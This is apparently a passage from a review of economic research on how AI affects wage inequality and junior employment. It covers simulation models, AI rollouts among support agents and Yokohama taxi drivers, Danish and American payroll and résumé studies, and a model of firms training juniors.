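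Suppose a consultant earns $150,000 a year and has $1 million in investments that return 4%, while a cleaner earns $30,000 and has no savings. AI cuts the consultant's pay by 10%, raises the cleaner's by 2% and increases the return on investments to 5.5%. The ratio of their wages falls from 5 to 4.4, but wage statistics leave out investment income. The consultant's investments earn an extra $15,000, which exactly makes up for her lost pay, and someone who lives on $10 million of investments receives an extra $150,000 a year.

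### When AI overtakes the best workers

None of these simulations follows AI from outperforming only some workers to outperforming all of them, as Benzell and Myers do for a single job. Althoff and Reichardt come closest, because their rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses every freelance programmer and customer service agent. But they represent this as more time saved, more tasks automated and lower skill requirements. In their model, a machine does an automatable task more cheaply than any worker could, so it never replaces only the weaker workers at a task. Better AI also simplifies tasks further, so inequality falls more in the rapid scenario than in the moderate one, whereas Benzell and Myers would look for a reversal.

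Freund and Mann set the machine's productivity just high enough to make automation worthwhile in every occupation. Acemoglu and Loebbing let machines improve relative to workers at each task, but in their model workers of only one skill level do any given task, so there is no gap between colleagues for a machine to narrow or widen. Ide and Talamàs vary AI's knowledge from low to high and get sharply different results for the least knowledgeable people, but their numbers are illustrative, not fitted to any real economy.

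Althoff and Reichardt's data could support such a simulation, since they already measure workers' skills and tasks' requirements on the same scale. The simulation would also need the machine's level on that scale. It could then apply Benzell and Myers's rule to the whole economy and show whether a narrowing of the 90–10 ratio would last.

| Model | Treatment of AI | Predicted direction and size |
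|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt, no adoption costs | Augments, automates and simplifies tasks | 90–10 wage ratio down 24% (13% to 33% across scenarios); average wages up 28% |
| Althoff and Reichardt, with adoption costs | The same, but introducing it costs 22% to 28% of a worker's output | 90–10 wage ratio down 15%; average wages up 0.3% |
| Acemoglu and Loebbing | Takes over tasks that machines did not do before | Wage inequality up, by more than if machines simply got cheaper; no figure given |
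| Freund and Mann, June 2026 | Automates part of each task, mostly information processing, and shifts time to the rest | Slight fall in wage inequality; average changes by wage level between about −1% and +3% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Raises productivity and lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation | An occupation's pay rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger |
| Carpena and Galle, in RFBerlin's summary | Raises productivity in exposed occupations, replacing some workers and helping others | Slight fall in income inequality; real income up 8.7% |
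| Rockall and colleagues | Takes over tasks of high earners, who also own most capital | Wage inequality can fall while wealth inequality rises much more |

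## Records from workplaces, payrolls and job advertisements

The simulations assume how firms and workers will respond to AI, while employers' records show how some have responded so far. Some records track workers in a single job as an AI tool was introduced, and others cover hiring and pay across thousands of firms.

### Rollouts inside one job

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staged introduction of an AI assistant, comparing agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The 2023 version of the paper reported a 34% gain for novices and low-skilled agents. A gain of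 that size would close about two thirds of the difference between a novice who resolved two issues an hour and an expert who resolved three.

A staged rollout is weaker evidence than a randomised trial if managers choose who goes first, but the result agrees with most of the trials. It also resembles what Benzell and Myers predict for a machine of middling capability, apart from the small loss of quality among the best workers. Ni and colleagues saw a similar loss among Alibaba's best agents, although the conversations in the staged rollout were about technical support for businesses and were relatively long and complex.

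Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think the assistant spread the best agents' methods to the others. A machine that mainly copies the best agents will have trouble surpassing them, so it could stay in the intermediate stage for a long time. Systems that also learn in other ways don't have this limit.

The second rollout took place in Japan before chatbots were common. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied AI Navi, a program that suggests routes on which the driver of an empty taxi is likely to find a customer. In December 2019 its developer offered it free to roughly 500 drivers in Yokohama, who could turn it on and off. These drivers spent about 58% of their working time looking for customers.

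Kanazawa and his co-authors compared searches by the same driver with AI Navi on and off, allowing for differences between districts and between hours. AI Navi cut search time by 5% on average. It cut search time by 7% for low-skilled drivers and did not change it for high-skilled drivers, which narrowed the gap between them by about 14%. The raw averages were 15.6 minutes with the program on and 11.7 minutes with it off, because drivers tended to turn it on when business was slow. The researchers ranked drivers by their searches in October and November. Luck in those months cannot explain why only low-skilled drivers benefited, because it would have evened out whether the program was on or off.

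The gap narrowed much less than in the support example, perhaps because forecasting demand is only part of finding customers. Good drivers also stop at the front of the queue at a red light, where people can see that the taxi is free, and AI Navi does not help with that. Drivers used it on only 5% of their searches, and the trial covered about 6% of the city's taxi drivers. If every taxi had it, many would head for the same streets, and some of the gain would probably disappear.

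### Whether pay followed output

The taxi drivers receive a fixed share of the fares they collect, usually between 45% and 60%. A driver who finds customers 7% faster can fit about 4% more trips into the same hours, which raises his commission by about 4%. But his employer also guarantees him a basic salary so that he never earns less than the minimum wage, so for the weakest drivers the gain can go entirely to the company. If the minimum for a shift is ¥8,000 and a driver's commission is ¥7,500, using AI Navi all day raises the commission to about ¥7,800, and he still takes home ¥8,000.

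Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for an effect of AI chatbots on workers' pay in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if not. But they already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out, and the gap has not changed since. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

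Some workers may overestimate how much time they save. Others may prefer easier work to a raise, and 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Slow wage negotiations are a less convincing explanation, since most of these workers negotiate every year, and the result was the same for software developers as for teachers, whose pay is set centrally. Comparing users with non-users would miss a change that affected both groups equally, but Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the exposed occupations kept a steady 20% of the country's hours and earnings. Gains for some users are also unlikely to have cancelled losses for others, because 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

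Chatbot users changed occupations more often, especially to move into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This fits the idea that AI lets people into jobs they could not do before. However, people often change occupation for better pay, with or without AI, and newcomers to a job may simply find chatbots more useful than experienced workers do. These switchers were too few to affect the average.

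### Young workers in exposed occupations

In the United States, the clearest change is in the number of young people in certain jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age.

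Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the change barely affects total employment, which rose by about 6% across all occupations and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

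Firms mostly reduced hiring and did not dismiss more people. Young workers' departure rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. In Sweden, too, employers mainly hired fewer 22- to 25-year-olds, and the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the change in hiring, according to ProMarket. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their most recent recruits first, which makes it harder to lay off other staff, but American employers have no such general rule.

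The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to measure how much of the use in each occupation automated tasks and how much complemented the worker. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with no clear difference for workers in their forties. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40 and no clear change for young workers.

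Something other than AI may explain part of the shortfall. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic damaged young people's education, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case this comparison removes part of its effect.

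Exposed jobs for young people gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs during the pandemic boom of 2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the gain by the time ChatGPT came out. The other 17 came afterwards, so a return to pre-pandemic levels cannot explain them.

Higher interest rates are another possible cause, because they could also reduce job openings. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American share prices rise by more than 70% from November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%, which many people took as a sign of AI. In the payroll data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate for young workers. That check is imperfect, because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020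 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods.

The size of the decline may also be particular to ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. So the decline among young office workers in those industries is probably real, but its size in the whole economy is uncertain.

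Basic pay has changed much less than employment. Among young people starting a new job, pay has no clear relation to AI exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, those in exposed occupations received somewhat smaller raises, whatever their age. These records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a larger part of pay in the best-paid exposed jobs. Pay may also be slow to adjust, or the effects that Autor and Thompson describe may cancel out, with AI taking over expert tasks in some jobs and inexpert tasks in others.

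Wage records also leave out people firms did not hire. If some juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise, as may have happened among accounting clerks. The gap between the highest and lowest wages can still stay the same.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

Occupations differ in many ways besides exposure to AI, so some economists compare firms instead. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, fewer than 4% of the firms but with about 16% of the jobs.

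Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. According to the May 2026 version of the study, it then fell at adopters and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The junior decline again came mainly from reduced hiring, and juniors at adopting firms became slightly more likely to be promoted.

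Adopters tend to be larger, and they may have reacted differently to rising interest rates or to the end of the pandemic technology boom. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and controlled for industry-wide trends for each group. The decline was still about 9%. They found no sign that adopters' junior employment reacts more strongly to changes in monetary policy.

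The timing is harder to explain, because the decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when the technology was only a few months old and few firms could have automated much with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, since it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss her later, but they cannot test this with their data. If firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover.

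In Denmark, early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Early-career workers held about 8% of jobs, and the estimates rule out a gap of more than a third of a percentage point in that share between the two groups, or about 4% of early-career jobs. That limit is less than half the decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters in a similar period.

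The two studies define adoption very differently. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots, which costs little and may change little. The American adopters were a small minority that wanted to build AI into their work. As in Ide and Talamàs's model of firms, a system that carries out tasks competes with juniors more directly than a chatbot that gives advice. Danish firms may also have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had adopted it, and a comparison of adopters with other firms cannot detect that.

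The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common in offices, so they are weak evidence about 2026. But the American decline had already appeared by the end of 2024, so the date alone does not explain why the Danish and American results disagree.

### How novices can gain while firms need fewer of them

Trials and rollouts mostly show that AI helps novices most, but the American records show firms hiring fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile these findings by pointing out, as Lichtinger does about trials, that juniors and seniors usually do different tasks.

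Suppose a support desk receives 100 routine and 100 difficult cases a day. Ten juniors handle ten routine cases each, and ten seniors handle ten difficult cases each. An AI assistant raises each junior's output by 34%, the gain for novices in the early version of the customer-support study, and does not change the seniors' output. The desk now needs only seven or eight juniors for the same routine cases. If the AI also answers 40 of the routine cases on its own, the desk needs only four or five juniors, but it still needs ten seniors.

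Juniors could regain some work if the assistant made them good enough for difficult cases. If they took over 20 of these a day, at ten each, the desk would need two more juniors and two fewer seniors. Job advertisements are one way to check whether this is happening. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match the text of advertisements to standard lists of tasks. After 2023, tasks exposed to AI became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors. Tasks that seniors had usually done did not measurably shift into junior jobs.

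Job advertisements are an imperfect record of hiring because AI makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite evidence that employers with AI tools post more vacancies but are less intent on filling them.

Extra demand could also keep all ten juniors busy, but the desk would need 34% more routine cases if the assistant only sped the juniors up, and more than twice as many if the AI answered 40% of those cases by itself. Hosseini and Lichtinger exclude this possibility by holding a firm's output fixed. Their result also depends on firms needing routine and difficult work in fairly fixed proportions. A firm that could sell much more of the routine service once it became cheap might hire more juniors.

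### What juniors give in return for training

Firms hire juniors partly to develop future experts. But an employer who pays for training risks losing the trained worker to a rival. Firms can reduce this risk by having juniors do simple work that earns back the cost of training while they learn. A law firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* (named after the economist Gary Becker). If an AI system can review contracts almost for free, the associate can no longer pay for her training this way.

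Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). In their model, AI makes a beginner's simple work less valuable, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which leaves more to teach. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. Training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

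In a simplified version of the model, a trainee cannot pay for her training and can leave at any time, so the senior partner passes on knowledge gradually. At each moment she must know little enough that staying to learn the rest is worth more to her than leaving. If she values income a year from now at about 20% less than income today, her output can grow by about 20% a year, and the partner keeps what she produces during the training. Longer training gives the partner more years of her work, but she has to start out knowing less. The best length for the partner is five years, during which her output grows by a factor of *e*.

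The table applies this to a lawyer who produces $300,000 a year once trained. The partner's gain is the value of the trainee's work, discounted to the start of the training.

| What AI can do alone in a year | Trained lawyer's output | Ratio | Length of training | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | | 5 years | $552,000 |
| Work worth $60,000 | $300,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
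| Work worth $150,000 | $300,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| Work worth $240,000 | $300,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $268,000 |
| Work worth $240,000 | $700,000 | 2.9 | 5 years | $1,288,000 |

A modest AI changes nothing, because the partner would have taught the trainee more than the AI can do on the first day. Once the AI can do more than a new trainee used to, she must know more before she is useful, and the partner has less left to teach her in exchange for her work. In the fourth row, the partner's gain has halved and may no longer cover the cost of hiring her. The last row has the same AI, but a trained lawyer produces far more with its help, and the partner gains more from training her than in any earlier row.

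The argument fits the fall in junior hiring, but so does the simpler explanation that firms need fewer people for routine work. The argument also leaves out what AI can teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence that support agents learned from their AI assistant and that their English became more fluent. If AI makes teaching cheaper, a firm needs less work from trainees in return. Firms could also ask trainees to accept lower pay for some years after their training, and governments could offer grants or loans, though Rayo notes that both would be costly.

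If Garicano and Rayo are right, today's tools would narrow the gap between novices and experts, but a shortage of new experts would later widen it by raising the pay of those who had been trained. The first people affected are still in their twenties, so it is too early to test this with employment records.

### Age and seniority as measures of skill

Benzell and Myers's prediction is about skill, but most of these records sort people by age or rank. A 24-year-old may be the best programmer in her team, and a 50-year-old who has just moved into accounting is a novice. The seniority ratings in the résumé data average three scores, based on a person's current job, work history and age, so they are a poor measure of how well anyone does the work. The taxi study measured skill better, because it ranked drivers by how quickly they had found customers.

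Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors by the university they had attended. The decline in jobs was largest among graduates of mid-ranked universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones. If AI mainly replaced the weakest workers, graduates of the least prestigious universities should have lost the most jobs. Pay may partly explain the pattern, since a firm might keep the cheapest juniors as well as the best, but prestige is also only a rough guide to skill.

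Many young people in exposed occupations have degrees, so they are not the weakest workers in the economy. When firms stop hiring them, well-educated people lose entry-level jobs that lead to well-paid work, and some take jobs that people with less education would otherwise have had. The effect on wage inequality depends on where both groups end up working, and records of employment by age and occupation do not show that.

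A change in hiring can also distort measurements of the output gap. Suppose a desk's novices resolve two issues an hour and its experienced agents resolve three or four. If the novices leave and the firm does not replace them, the desk's records will show the gap between the best and worst agents halving from two issues an hour to one, although no agent has improved.
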